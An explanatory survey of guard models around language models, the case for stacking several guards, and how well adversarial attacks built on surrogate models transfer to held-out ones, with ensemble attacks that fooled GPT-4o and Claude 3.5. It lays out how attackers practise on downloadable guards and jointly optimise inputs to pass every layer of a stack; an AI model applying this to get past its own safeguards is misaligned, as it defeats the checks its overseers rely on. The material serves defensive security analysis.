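# How well adversarial attacks transfer across ensembles of guard models

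## Guard models, adversarial inputs and the argument for stacking

A guard model is a separate model that reads the text going into or coming out of a language model and decides whether to block it. Language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in answer to a prompt. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack, but the training is imperfect and users sometimes find a way around it. A guard model adds a second check. Many developers run several checks at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. How well this works depends largely on transfer, which is how often an input built to fool one model also fools a different one.

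### What a guard model does and where it sits

Most guard models are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in this case "allow" and "block". A typical guard scores how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks it when the score passes a threshold the developer has set. The user often then gets a stock refusal, but when a cybersecurity guard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, a less capable Anthropic model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

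In *SoK*, a survey of guards against misuse, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort the guards by when they act. A guard in front of the language model checks the prompt. It can stop a request before the model processes it, but it has to predict from the request alone what the answer would contain. A guard behind the model checks the actual response, but may lack the context needed to interpret it. A guard can also work inside the model, on its activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output.

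Anthropic has tried all of these positions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how the company replaced a pair of guards, one on the prompt and one on the response, with a single "exchange classifier". This classifier first evaluates the prompt alone. As the model generates its response, the classifier then evaluates each small batch of new text together with the prompt.

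For the inside position the same team trained a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(W·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, W the list of weights, b a learned constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The language model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or a piece of one), compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters. Only someone with access to a model's internals can use such a probe, so a business that rents another company's model over the internet usually can't.

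Safeguards form a stack when an attack must get past every one of them to succeed, so two guards around one model do not always make a stack. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cascade for everyday use. The probe checks all traffic and sends only the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a larger guard, and a weighted average of the two scores then determines the verdict. The cascade uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute, but an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the larger guard. The whole cascade therefore counts as one layer of a stack, and the language model's own trained refusals count as another.

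### Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Suppose a program that labels photographs recognises a picture of a cat. An attacker with a copy of the program can work out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or slightly darker would lower the score for "cat", and change it accordingly. The picture still looks the same to a person, but the program now labels it "toaster". The attacker's changes work because they all lower the "cat" score, whereas random changes of the same size would rarely change the label.

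Attackers change words or characters in text because it has no pixel values to adjust slightly. For example, a program that classifies film reviews might correctly mark "the plot was dull" as negative. If an attacker replaces "dull" with "soporific", a word that was rare in its training data, the label could change to positive, although no human reader would take the sentence for praise.

A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Jailbreaks differ in reach. Some unlock a single answer, and Anthropic reserves the term "universal jailbreak" for a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. Where a guard is in place, a jailbreak has two things to do at once, and Wang and colleagues write this down as a condition. For a guard that reads the prompt P, with R the model's response and G the harmful goal, an attack succeeds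 only if

Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true.

An attack succeeds only if the guard lets the prompt through and the language model's response serves the harmful goal. A prompt disguised so heavily that the model can't interpret it fails, even if it gets past the guard.

### How researchers score attacks and guards

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal on a given model or stack. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from the share of attempts that pass the guard, because the language model may still refuse. If a guard lets through 20 of 100 attempts and the model refuses 12 of those 20, the guard has missed 20%, but the attack success rate against the guard and model together is 8%.

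A success rate also means little without the number of attempts. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to an international review of AI safety research, reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The success rate of a single attempt can be far lower.

An attacker with white-box access can inspect a model's inner workings, especially its learned weights, and calculate how each small change to an input changes the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which for a guard may be only a yes or no. Companies mostly keep the guards on their own products closed, but anyone can download a number of other guard models, and an attacker can practise on those.

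A surrogate model is one that the attacker can inspect and uses to build the attack. The attacker or a researcher then tries the finished attack on a held-out model, which played no part in building it. The transfer rate is the share of attacks built on surrogate models that also succeed on a held-out model. If 200 inputs get past a downloaded guard and 30 of them also get past a company's closed guard, the transfer rate is 15%.

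Guards can also cause false refusals, which are harmless requests that a guard blocks or a model refuses. Setting a guard's threshold so that it blocks more readily means it misses less harm but turns away more harmless users. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity guards to block some requests that are probably benign, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It blocked almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

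False refusals can also be rare. Cunningham and colleagues ran their cascade for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, so it falsely refused at most one query in 2,000. An earlier generation of the system had flagged 0.38%.

### Who recommends stacking, and on what grounds

Engineers call the practice defense in depth, and it is much older than language models. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of nuclear power, where operators pair reliable plants with surveillance and emergency plans in case the plants fail. The standard picture is a row of Swiss cheese slices, each with holes, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

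Bengio and colleagues apply the same picture to AI. They argue for layering safeguards because every current technique has flaws, and when one safeguard fails, another may still hold. Their layers run from the model's training, through guards at the time of use, to monitoring after release and the resilience of society.

The leading companies make much the same argument. Anthropic writes that no single safety mechanism defends Fable 5 perfectly, but that the mechanisms together make the model very difficult to misuse. In a later post on the model, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its guards. OpenAI had a pressing reason to add layers in September 2026, when it judged that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stack of trained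 refusals, guards (including some that read activations) and offline detection of abuse, and warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

These claims are modest. It is hard to dispute that a second guard may catch what the first one misses, but that leaves open how often this will happen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers and nobody says how much a layer helps. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites a stronger argument from Verma and colleagues (2025), who recommend stacks because different defenses are likely to make uncorrelated mistakes. If that is true, adding a layer should help a great deal.

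### The stacking argument

Spelled out, the bolder case has four premises. A miss, in what follows, is a harmful input that a safeguard fails to stop.

1. Each guard misses few harmful inputs.
2. An attack built to pass one guard seldom passes a different one.
3. The guards' misses are therefore independent, so the stack's miss rate is the product of theirs.
4. The attacker cannot search against the stack itself.

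The conclusion is that each added guard cuts attack success by a constant factor.

If three guards each miss 10% of harmful inputs and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same input 0.1% of the time. Of 10,000 harmful inputs, the first guard lets through 1,000, the second lets through 100 of those, and the third lets through 10 of those. This 0.1% is the joint miss rate, meaning the share of harmful inputs that every safeguard in the stack misses. Each additional independent guard of the same quality would divide the joint miss rate by ten, so a fourth would bring it to 0.01%.

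Now suppose that all three guards miss the same 10% of harmful inputs. The first again lets 1,000 through, and the second and third let through the same 1,000. The joint miss rate stays at 10%, so the stack catches no more than one guard would. Each guard has the same miss rate in both cases, so a developer who knows only the individual miss rates cannot tell whether the stack misses one harmful input in a thousand or one in ten.

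Dung and Mai illustrate the same contrast with ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1. They discuss AI safety techniques in general, not guard models, but the arithmetic is the same. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases, which is far better than a single layer that fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and the single layer is the better choice.

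Three guards that each miss a different tenth of the harmful inputs would together miss none, which is better than if their misses were independent. But the variety among guards that reduces joint misses also increases false refusals. If each guard refuses 1% of harmless requests, the stack refuses about 3% of them when those refusals are independent (1 − 0.99³), but only 1% when all three guards refuse the same requests.

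The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is weaker than the word "therefore" suggests. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful inputs, independence requires the second to miss exactly 10% of those that got past the first. Suppose it misses 30% of them. One could still say that attacks "seldom" carry over, yet the pair now misses 3% of harmful inputs, three times the 1% expected under independence. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, an extra safeguard helps whenever it blocks anything that the others admit, so the second guard is still worth having. A developer can therefore sensibly favor stacking without accepting premise 3, but cannot calculate the pair's miss rate by multiplying the individual rates.

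Premise 4 matters because even a small miss rate can let attacks through. If a stack misses 0.1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, without knowledge of the defense or feedback from it, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An adaptive attacker uses such knowledge or feedback and does not have to rely on chance.

Running a guard on a collection of harmful inputs and counting its misses tests premise 1, but the result depends heavily on whether the collection includes attacks aimed at that guard. Transfer experiments test premise 2, and researchers have run them on image classifiers, text classifiers, language models and guard models. Joint optimization is a harder test of premise 2, in which the attacker builds one input to fool several surrogate models at once and then tries it on a held-out model. Research on why attacks transfer is also relevant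 to premise 2, since it may indicate which guards are likely to share a weakness.

Testing premise 3 requires putting the same inputs through every safeguard and counting the joint misses, using mathematics from older studies of redundant machines and software. Testing premise 4 requires attacking the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against attacking each guard separately and then comparing which harmful requests got through. For a given request, the prompt that got past one guard is usually not the prompt that got past the other, so the comparison cannot show whether any single prompt would have got past both.

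## Attacks carried from one image classifier to another

Researchers have studied transfer longest in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. According to Premise 2 of the stacking argument, an attack built to pass one guard seldom passes a different one. Researchers can test a simple version of this claim on image classifiers by altering a picture until one classifier mislabels it, then checking whether a second classifier mislabels it too.

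### What counts as transfer

Call the surrogate model f and the held-out model g. The attacker takes a picture x with the correct label y and uses f to build an altered version x′, which may differ from x only by a limited amount. The attack works on the surrogate if f(x′) ≠ y, and it transfers if g(x′) ≠ y as well. The one-to-one transfer rate is

T(f → g) = (pictures with f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≠ y) / (pictures with f(x′) ≠ y).

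This formula describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance, and the attack transfers only if g(x′) = t. For example, if the attacker wants an image of a cat to be labelled "toaster", and f outputs "toaster" but g outputs "lampshade", the attack has transferred only in the untargeted sense.

In the attacks above, the attacker makes a new change for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model when added to many different pictures. "Universal" here means that the change works across inputs, as in "universal jailbreak". Transfer means that an attack works across models, and an attack can have either property without the other.

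*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, also lists transfer between tasks, such as from a classifier to a program that locates objects. Most of the experiments below are easier for the attacker because both classifiers sort the same kind of picture into the same labels, whereas two companies' guard models may define harm differently.

### From handwritten digits to commercial services

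Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture. To test whether such changes work only because of accidents in one network's training, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Pictures altered to fool a network trained on one half made a network trained on the other half err 5% to 8% of the time. That is a low rate, but the networks erred on only about 2% of unaltered digits, and random noise of the same size barely raised that rate.

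The team then made the same changes larger, from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Error rates across the two halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the same size still caused less than 3%. Even in this first experiment on transfer, the results varied greatly with how much the attacker could change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

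x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ∇ₓJ lists how the loss responds to each pixel. The formula moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that models fooled by the same picture often give the same wrong digit. They built attacks on a deep network and tried them on a much simpler one-layer classifier. When both were wrong, the simple classifier gave the same digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a third model, with a deliberately different design, the figure was 54.3%. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the nine wrong digits, it would be about 11%.

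*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed that transfer was a practical threat. The attacker has neither the target model nor its training data, and can only send it pictures and see the labels it returns. The attacker generates artificial pictures, collects the target's labels for them, and trains a "substitute" model on the result. The attacker then builds attacks on the substitute and sends them to the target. A network hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of these attacks. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) needed only 800 queries to build substitutes for models hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's model then mislabelled 96.19% of the attack pictures, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

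The researchers had set up the attacked models under their own accounts, although these numbers are often quoted as if the companies' own products had failed. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was one that customers train on their own data, not Google's ready-made image recognition service. Applying the figures to guards raises another problem, because the target labelled the substitute's training data and so was not strictly a held-out model. A model trained to imitate a target should resemble it more closely than an unrelated guard would.

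The second paper also tested transfer without any imitation, between five quite different kinds of classifier trained on handwritten digits. Results varied enormously. Decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, mislabelled between 47% and 89% of attack pictures built on other kinds of model, while a deep neural network mislabelled between 1% and 38%. Papernot and colleagues also let all five classifiers vote. The vote came out wrong on up to 44% of the pictures, so variety alone did not make the group safe. (A vote is easier to defeat than a stack, since the attacker does not have to fool every member.)

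### Five networks and a hundred photographs

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved from digits, which are small, simple pictures with ten possible labels, to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used five publicly available networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and versions of ResNet with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, so that any later mistake would come from the alteration.

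They measured the size of an alteration by its root mean square deviation:

RMSD = √( Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / N )

Here xᵢ is one of the N pixel values, each between 0 and 255. In the main experiments the RMSD was about 23, or 9% of the full range.

Each network took a turn as the surrogate. The untargeted attacks always fooled the surrogate, and they fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of the altered photographs, depending on the pair. The average over the twenty pairs was about 80%. If two such networks formed a stack, an attacker with a copy of one would get past both about four times in five.

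Some of those mistakes had little to do with the attack, because alterations this large cause errors even when they are random. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of the same size, the networks labelled between 67% (GoogLeNet) and 86% of the photographs correctly. The attacks caused far more mistakes than the noise did.

Attacks built on VGG-16, which has a different design, transferred to ResNet-50 at least as well as attacks built on other ResNets. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 17% of the pictures built on VGG-16, 18% of those built on ResNet-152 and 21% of those built on ResNet-101. With 100 photographs, differences of this size could be chance, but there is no sign that a different design gave any protection.

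The targeted attacks came out the other way. Liu and colleagues chose for each photograph a target label far from its true meaning. The surrogate gave that label every time, and the held-out networks gave it in 0% to 4% of cases. Larger alterations barely helped, with a maximum of 5% at an RMSD of about 31. (Building each picture against four networks at once helped a great deal.)

Both results can hold at once because an attack can fool a held-out network without making it give the label the attacker chose. The team's test on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, shows this. The researchers knew nothing about Clarifai's design or training data and did not query it to build their attacks. They sent it 100 targeted pictures built on VGG-16 and judged the answers by hand. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the pictures, and something close to the target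 for 2%. The reported transfer rate therefore depends on whether any wrong label counts as success or only one close to the target.

### Other choices that change the figure

The permitted size of the alteration matters at least as much as the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues repeated their untargeted attack with smaller alterations, of about 1.2 to 1.6 RMSD. It still fooled the surrogate every time, but the other networks mislabelled only 0% to 16% of the pictures, down from 61% to 95%. Most current work limits how much any single pixel may change, often to 16 steps out of 255. That limit keeps the RMSD at or below 16, so the main attacks of 2016 altered their pictures more than today's usually do.

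Studies also differ in whether they leave out pictures that the held-out model gets wrong without an attack. Liu and colleagues left them out, but many others don't. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tests nine attacks on 181 models and reports error rates with and without an attack. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps per pixel, ordinary models mislabelled 24.2% of unaltered pictures and an average of 57.4% under attacks built on other ordinary models. One could report this as a 57% success rate, a rise of 33 percentage points, or success on roughly 44% of the pictures the models had got right. The last figure is closest to what Liu and colleagues measured.

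*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks under uniform conditions and counted every wrong label as a success. One target, a model trained to withstand attacks, mislabelled about 40% of the pictures under the weakest attacks and not many more under most of the stronger ones. It would probably have made most of these mistakes without any attack.

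The same benchmark shows why it matters whether one counts only the attacks that worked on the surrogate. The single-step method of 2014 fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of the pictures and the held-out VGG-16 on 54.6%. VGG-16 must therefore have misclassified some pictures on which the attack had failed against ResNet-50. Those pictures count towards the success rate on VGG-16, but not towards the transfer rate T defined above.

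T(f → g) and T(g → f) can also differ widely. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on the same half of their digit images. Attacks built on the smaller network fooled the larger one 26.2% of the time, against 6.25% in reverse. Among the ImageNet networks, attacks built on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 in 61% of cases, and those built on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet in 89%. The security of a stack may therefore depend on which of its guards the attacker can download.

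A poor choice of surrogate can also make a model look safer than it is. Fenaux and colleagues tested models hardened against altered pictures. On a set of small pictures in ten categories, attacks built on ordinary models raised the hardened models' error rate by 2.5 points on average, while attacks built on other hardened models raised it by 7 to 9 points. Most earlier evaluations had used only ordinary surrogates, so they overestimated how well hardened models resist attacks.

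The file format can also affect whether an attack transfers. Several studies test altered pictures as unrounded numbers, but a real attacker would usually have to send an image file, which stores whole pixel values. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving each picture as a normal image file before testing it on the held-out model.

### Where transfer rates stand now

For most of their tests, Wang, Ge and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 16 steps per pixel. Of the seven held-out models without special defenses, three were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture, so they begin by combining neighboring pixels. The other four were vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compare them across the whole picture. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of five attacks on the surrogate and on four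 of the held-out models. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional, and ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (any wrong label) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM (any wrong label) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| OPS (any wrong label) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |
| Logit (chosen label) | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
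| L2T (chosen label) | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 |

I-FGSM replaces the single step of the 2014 attack with ten smaller ones. It almost always fools the surrogate, but the pictures it produces fit that network too closely to work well on others. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, tries many random variations while it builds the picture, so the result depends less on the peculiarities of one network. It fooled each of the seven undefended held-out models on at least 90% of the photographs. Ordinary mistakes can explain very little of this, since ViT mislabelled only 7.5% of the pictures under I-FGSM and its error rate on unaltered pictures is unlikely to be much higher.

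The weaker attacks transferred much better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 than to ViT, which suggests a barrier between convolutional networks and transformers. The gap nearly disappears with OPS. Attacks built on ViT don't show much of a barrier either. The best of them fooled the four convolutional networks on 77% to 91% of the photographs and the three other transformers on 81% to 93%. Another, TGR, fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled any of the other transformers. VGG-16 seems easy to fool with attacks built on almost any model, so testing on it alone would reveal little about differences between designs.

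OPS is the best of more than a hundred methods, and the typical one does much worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) that attacks without access to the target are far less successful than attacks with it, which fits most rows of the benchmark. Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that a number of newer attacks do no better than older ones, and they blame unfair comparisons that leave out the strongest earlier methods. The best attack matters more to a defender than the average one, because an attacker can choose which to use.

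Targeted transfer has improved the most. In 2016, targeted attacks built on a single surrogate made another network output the chosen label in at most 5% of cases. L2T, which searches for the most useful combination of image transformations at every step, succeeded in 41.5% to 93.6% of cases across the seven undefended models, with smaller alterations than Liu and colleagues had allowed. Its targeted attacks take far more computation than its untargeted ones, with 300 steps per image instead of 10. Most research still focuses on untargeted attacks, which are easier. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026), for example, counts any wrong label as a success.

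### A classifier with only two labels

A typical guard has two labels, "allow" and "block". When the input is harmful, the only wrong answer is "allow", which is also the answer the attacker wants. The conditions g(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) = t are therefore the same, so the two measures that gave 57% and 2% on Clarifai would give the same number for a guard. It is not obvious which of the two vision results a guard's developer should worry about.

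There is a good argument that untargeted attacks are the better comparison for guard models. Targeted attacks failed in 2016 largely because held-out networks made mistakes other than the one the attacker wanted. Even when Liu and colleagues built untargeted attacks on VGG-16, pairs of networks that both mislabelled an image agreed on the wrong label, out of 999 possible, in only 13% to 40% of cases. Goodfellow and colleagues used digits, which left only nine wrong labels, and found agreement of 54% to 85% between their deep network and the two others. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a guard has only one wrong label to give, and it is the one the attacker wants, so two guards that are both wrong always agree.

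An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and some wrong labels are very close to the right one. Pugs and French bulldogs are separate categories, for example, so getting a classifier to mistake one for the other counts as a success. An attacker facing a guard model has to move a prompt from "harmful" to "harmless", which may be much further. This is more like a targeted attack, where the attacker has to reach one particular region. Liu and colleagues examined a flat slice through the space of possible images around one photograph and found at most 21 of the 1,000 labels in it. Image experiments can't show how much of the space around a harmful prompt a guard would label "harmless".

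Szegedy and colleagues attacked a two-label classifier that decided only whether a photograph showed a car. Tiny changes to the photographs made it miss cars it had recognised before. A guard model makes the same kind of error when it misses a harmful input, but the researchers did not report testing the altered photographs on a second car classifier.

On balance, the untargeted results are the closer analogue because they define success as a guard attacker would, though they probably overstate how easily an attack would transfer between guards. The choice between targeted and untargeted results mattered a great deal in 2016. It matters less now because the best attacks transfer to most undefended networks even when the attacker chooses the label, and premise 2 fails for those networks on either measure. Guards may still be harder to attack in this way than image classifiers, because an attacker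 can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel, and the altered prompt must still draw a harmful answer from the language model behind the guard.

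## Attacks optimized jointly against several models

An attacker who can download one surrogate can usually download several, and can then optimize a single picture to fool them all. Most researchers call this an ensemble attack. The idea is that a picture that fools several different models probably exploits a weakness they share, so a held-out model is more likely to have it too. Wang, Ge and colleagues credit the first such attack to Yanpei Liu and colleagues. That team's single-surrogate attacks of 2016 fooled other networks about 80% of the time but almost never made them give a chosen label.

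### The objective

Suppose the attacker has T surrogates, f₁ to f_T, and wants the picture x to receive the label t. The attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that solves

minimize (1/T) · Σᵢ J(fᵢ(x′), t), subject to |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j.

J is again the loss, measured here against the chosen label t. The attacker works out how to change each pixel to lower each surrogate's loss, averages these changes across the surrogates, adjusts the image slightly in that direction and repeats. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead raises the average loss for the correct label.

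In 2016 the team instead averaged the probabilities that the surrogates gave to t and took the loss of that average. Suppose three surrogates give t a probability of 0.99 and a fourth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.745 and its loss (minus its natural logarithm) is only about 0.3, so the attacker gains little by fooling the fourth surrogate too. Averaging the four losses gives about 1.2, nearly all of it from the fourth surrogate. A stack of guards stops an attack if even one guard catches it, so an attacker facing a stack would prefer to average the losses.

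*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares joint optimization to training a model. (Despite the surnames, this is a different team from the one of 2016.) A developer adjusts a model to fit training pictures, then tests it on new ones. In joint optimization, the attacker adjusts a picture to fool the surrogates, which serve as training data, then tests it on a held-out model. An attack that fools only its surrogates has overfitted. Using a single surrogate is like training on a single picture, so adding more ought to help.

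### Four networks against a fifth

Yanpei Liu and colleagues tested this with the same five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs. They left out each network in turn, built attacks on the other four and tried them on the one left out. The table gives the results in percent. For comparison, the last column shows the lowest accuracy that any single surrogate's attacks had produced.

| Held-out network | Gave the chosen label | Still correct, four surrogates | Still correct, best single surrogate |
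|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38 | 0 | 19 |
| ResNet-101 | 43 | 1 | 13 |
| ResNet-50 | 46 | 2 | 17 |
| VGG-16 | 24 | 6 | 19 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 5 | 5 |

When attacks were optimized against one surrogate, held-out networks gave the chosen label in at most 5% of cases, even with equally large alterations (an RMSD of about 31). Jointly optimized untargeted attacks needed smaller alterations than single-surrogate ones, with an RMSD of about 17 instead of 23, and still left the held-out networks with almost no correct answers. Every held-out network except GoogLeNet did worse than under the best single surrogate.

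The three ResNets gave the chosen label most often. This may be because the surrogates for each held-out ResNet included the other two, whereas VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely related networks in the group. Five networks are too few to be sure of this explanation.

The untargeted attacks also fooled all four of their surrogates every time. An attacker with copies of four of the five networks would therefore have got at least 94% of these images past a stack of all five. The targeted attacks were less reliable even on their own surrogates, which gave the chosen label in 63% to 99% of cases. The team attributes this to their objective, which did not directly reward fooling each surrogate individually.

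The team also sent the jointly built pictures to Clarifai, the commercial labelling service. Clarifai returned a label close to the chosen one for 18% of them, compared with 2% of the pictures built on VGG-16 alone. Its labels were unrelated to the true content for 76% of the joint pictures and 57% of the VGG-16 ones. For a photograph of a pug that the attackers wanted labelled "sea lion", Clarifai's labels included "sea seal" and "ocean". The joint pictures had larger alterations than the single-surrogate ones (about 31 against 24), which may explain part of the difference, though larger alterations alone had barely helped on the five networks.

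### From one surrogate to 64

Four surrogates is a small training set. Chuan Liu and colleagues collected 64 image classifiers with many different designs and built targeted attacks on random groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, used 100 photographs and five target labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), and tried the results on seven held-out classifiers. The success rate rose roughly in a straight line each time the number of surrogates doubled:

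success rate = α log T + C.

The slope α depended mainly on the design of the held-out model, while C also varied with the target label and other settings. The fit is decent, with reported mean squared errors that correspond to typical misses of about 5 or 6 percentage points. Results for small groups were erratic because they depended heavily on which models were included.

Under this formula, doubling the number of surrogates, T, always adds the same amount, α log 2, to the success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time with one surrogate and 62% with 64. Going from 1 to 64 takes six doublings, so each adds 7 percentage points. The attacker needs one extra surrogate for the first 7 points and 32 for the last 7. Success rates can't exceed 100%, which the formula reaches at about 2,800 surrogates, so the real curve has to flatten before then.

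Adding surrogates may stop raising the success rate well before it reaches 100%, because there may be no picture within the distortion limit that fools every model. Chuan Liu and colleagues prove that if surrogates are independent random draws from the population of models under attack, the gap in average loss between the attacker's picture and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates. The team acknowledges that real surrogates are not independent draws, since all of them were trained on ImageNet. In the untargeted experiments, the team had to cut the distortion limit to 2 steps per pixel to see a straight line, because success quickly reached 100% with larger alterations.

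*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on AI shopping agents, includes an experiment in which success rose little after the second surrogate. The success rate against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was 13% or 16% with one surrogate, 41% with two, 43% with three and 45% with four. These rounded figures come from a small side experiment, so they show only that the straight-line trend isn't universal.

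Adding surrogates also causes a problem that Chuan Liu and colleagues call gradient conflict. A model's gradient gives the direction in which each pixel should move, and the 2016 team had already found that different models' gradients are almost at right angles to each other. If T gradients of equal length are all at right angles, their average is only 1/√T as long as each one, which is half for four surrogates and an eighth for 64. In the scaling experiments, plain averaging over many models made the search extremely slow. Success still rose with more surrogates, but the straight line appeared only with methods that favor directions the models have in common.

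Using many undefended surrogates also raised success against defended models. The gain was more than 20 points against models trained to withstand altered pictures, and more than 30 against DiffPure, one of the strongest methods for cleaning up a picture before it is classified.

### Making commercial models misread pictures

The abstract of the scaling paper reports a success rate above 90% on GPT-4o. To attack commercial models, the team used 12 versions of CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match pictures with their captions, instead of the 64 classifiers. They adjusted each photograph until the CLIP models represented it much like a picture of the target object, and let each pixel change by up to 16 steps, double the earlier limit. An attack succeeded if the commercial model's description of the picture mentioned the target.

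With the larger distortion limit, the pictures fooled GPT-4o 99% of the time when the target was a cat, 97% for a bird, 91% for a ship, 89% for a deer and 52% for a car, an average of about 86%. At the original limit of 8 steps, the rates were between 22% and 58%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was somewhat harder to fool, at 42% to 91% with the larger limit. These rates are high for models whose internals the attackers had never seen, but the choice of object and the permitted distortion clearly matter as much as the number of surrogates.

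The attack method also matters. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports 81.4% success on leading multimodal models with three surrogates, and between 60% and 75% with fewer. Its single-surrogate version did better than an earlier method that used three and succeeded 46.2% of the time. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used only one CLIP model to make several image search services and commercial models misread pictures. In one example, Claude 3.5 described a photograph of a chimpanzee as a large domestic chicken. The examples are hand-picked, but they show that a group of surrogates isn't always necessary.

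### What extra surrogates add in theory

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, work out how far an attack falls short of the best one possible. Let L(x′) be the average loss that a picture x′ causes across all the models it might meet, and let x* be the picture within the distortion limit for which this average is highest. The transfer error of x′ is

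TE(x′) = L(x*) − L(x′).

The attacker wants it to be as close to zero as possible. If each model outputs a number f(x′), the correct answer is y, and the loss is the squared difference between them, then

TE(x′) = L(x*) − (f̄(x′) − y)² − Var f(x′),

where f̄ is the average output of all the models and Var is the variance of their outputs. Yao and colleagues call the second term vulnerability, meaning how wrong the models are on average, and the third diversity, meaning how much they disagree. Larger values of either reduce the transfer error, though an attacker can't in general maximize both.

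A larger diversity term can raise the average loss without meaning that the attack fools more models. Suppose there are two models, the correct answer is +1, and any negative output is a mistake. An attack that makes both models output −1 causes a loss of 4 on each. An attack that makes them output −2.5 and 0.5 has the same average output but an average loss of 6.25, because the outputs vary more. The second attack transfers better when measured by average loss, but it fools only one model. Only the first attack would get past a stack of the two models, because every guard in a stack has to fail.

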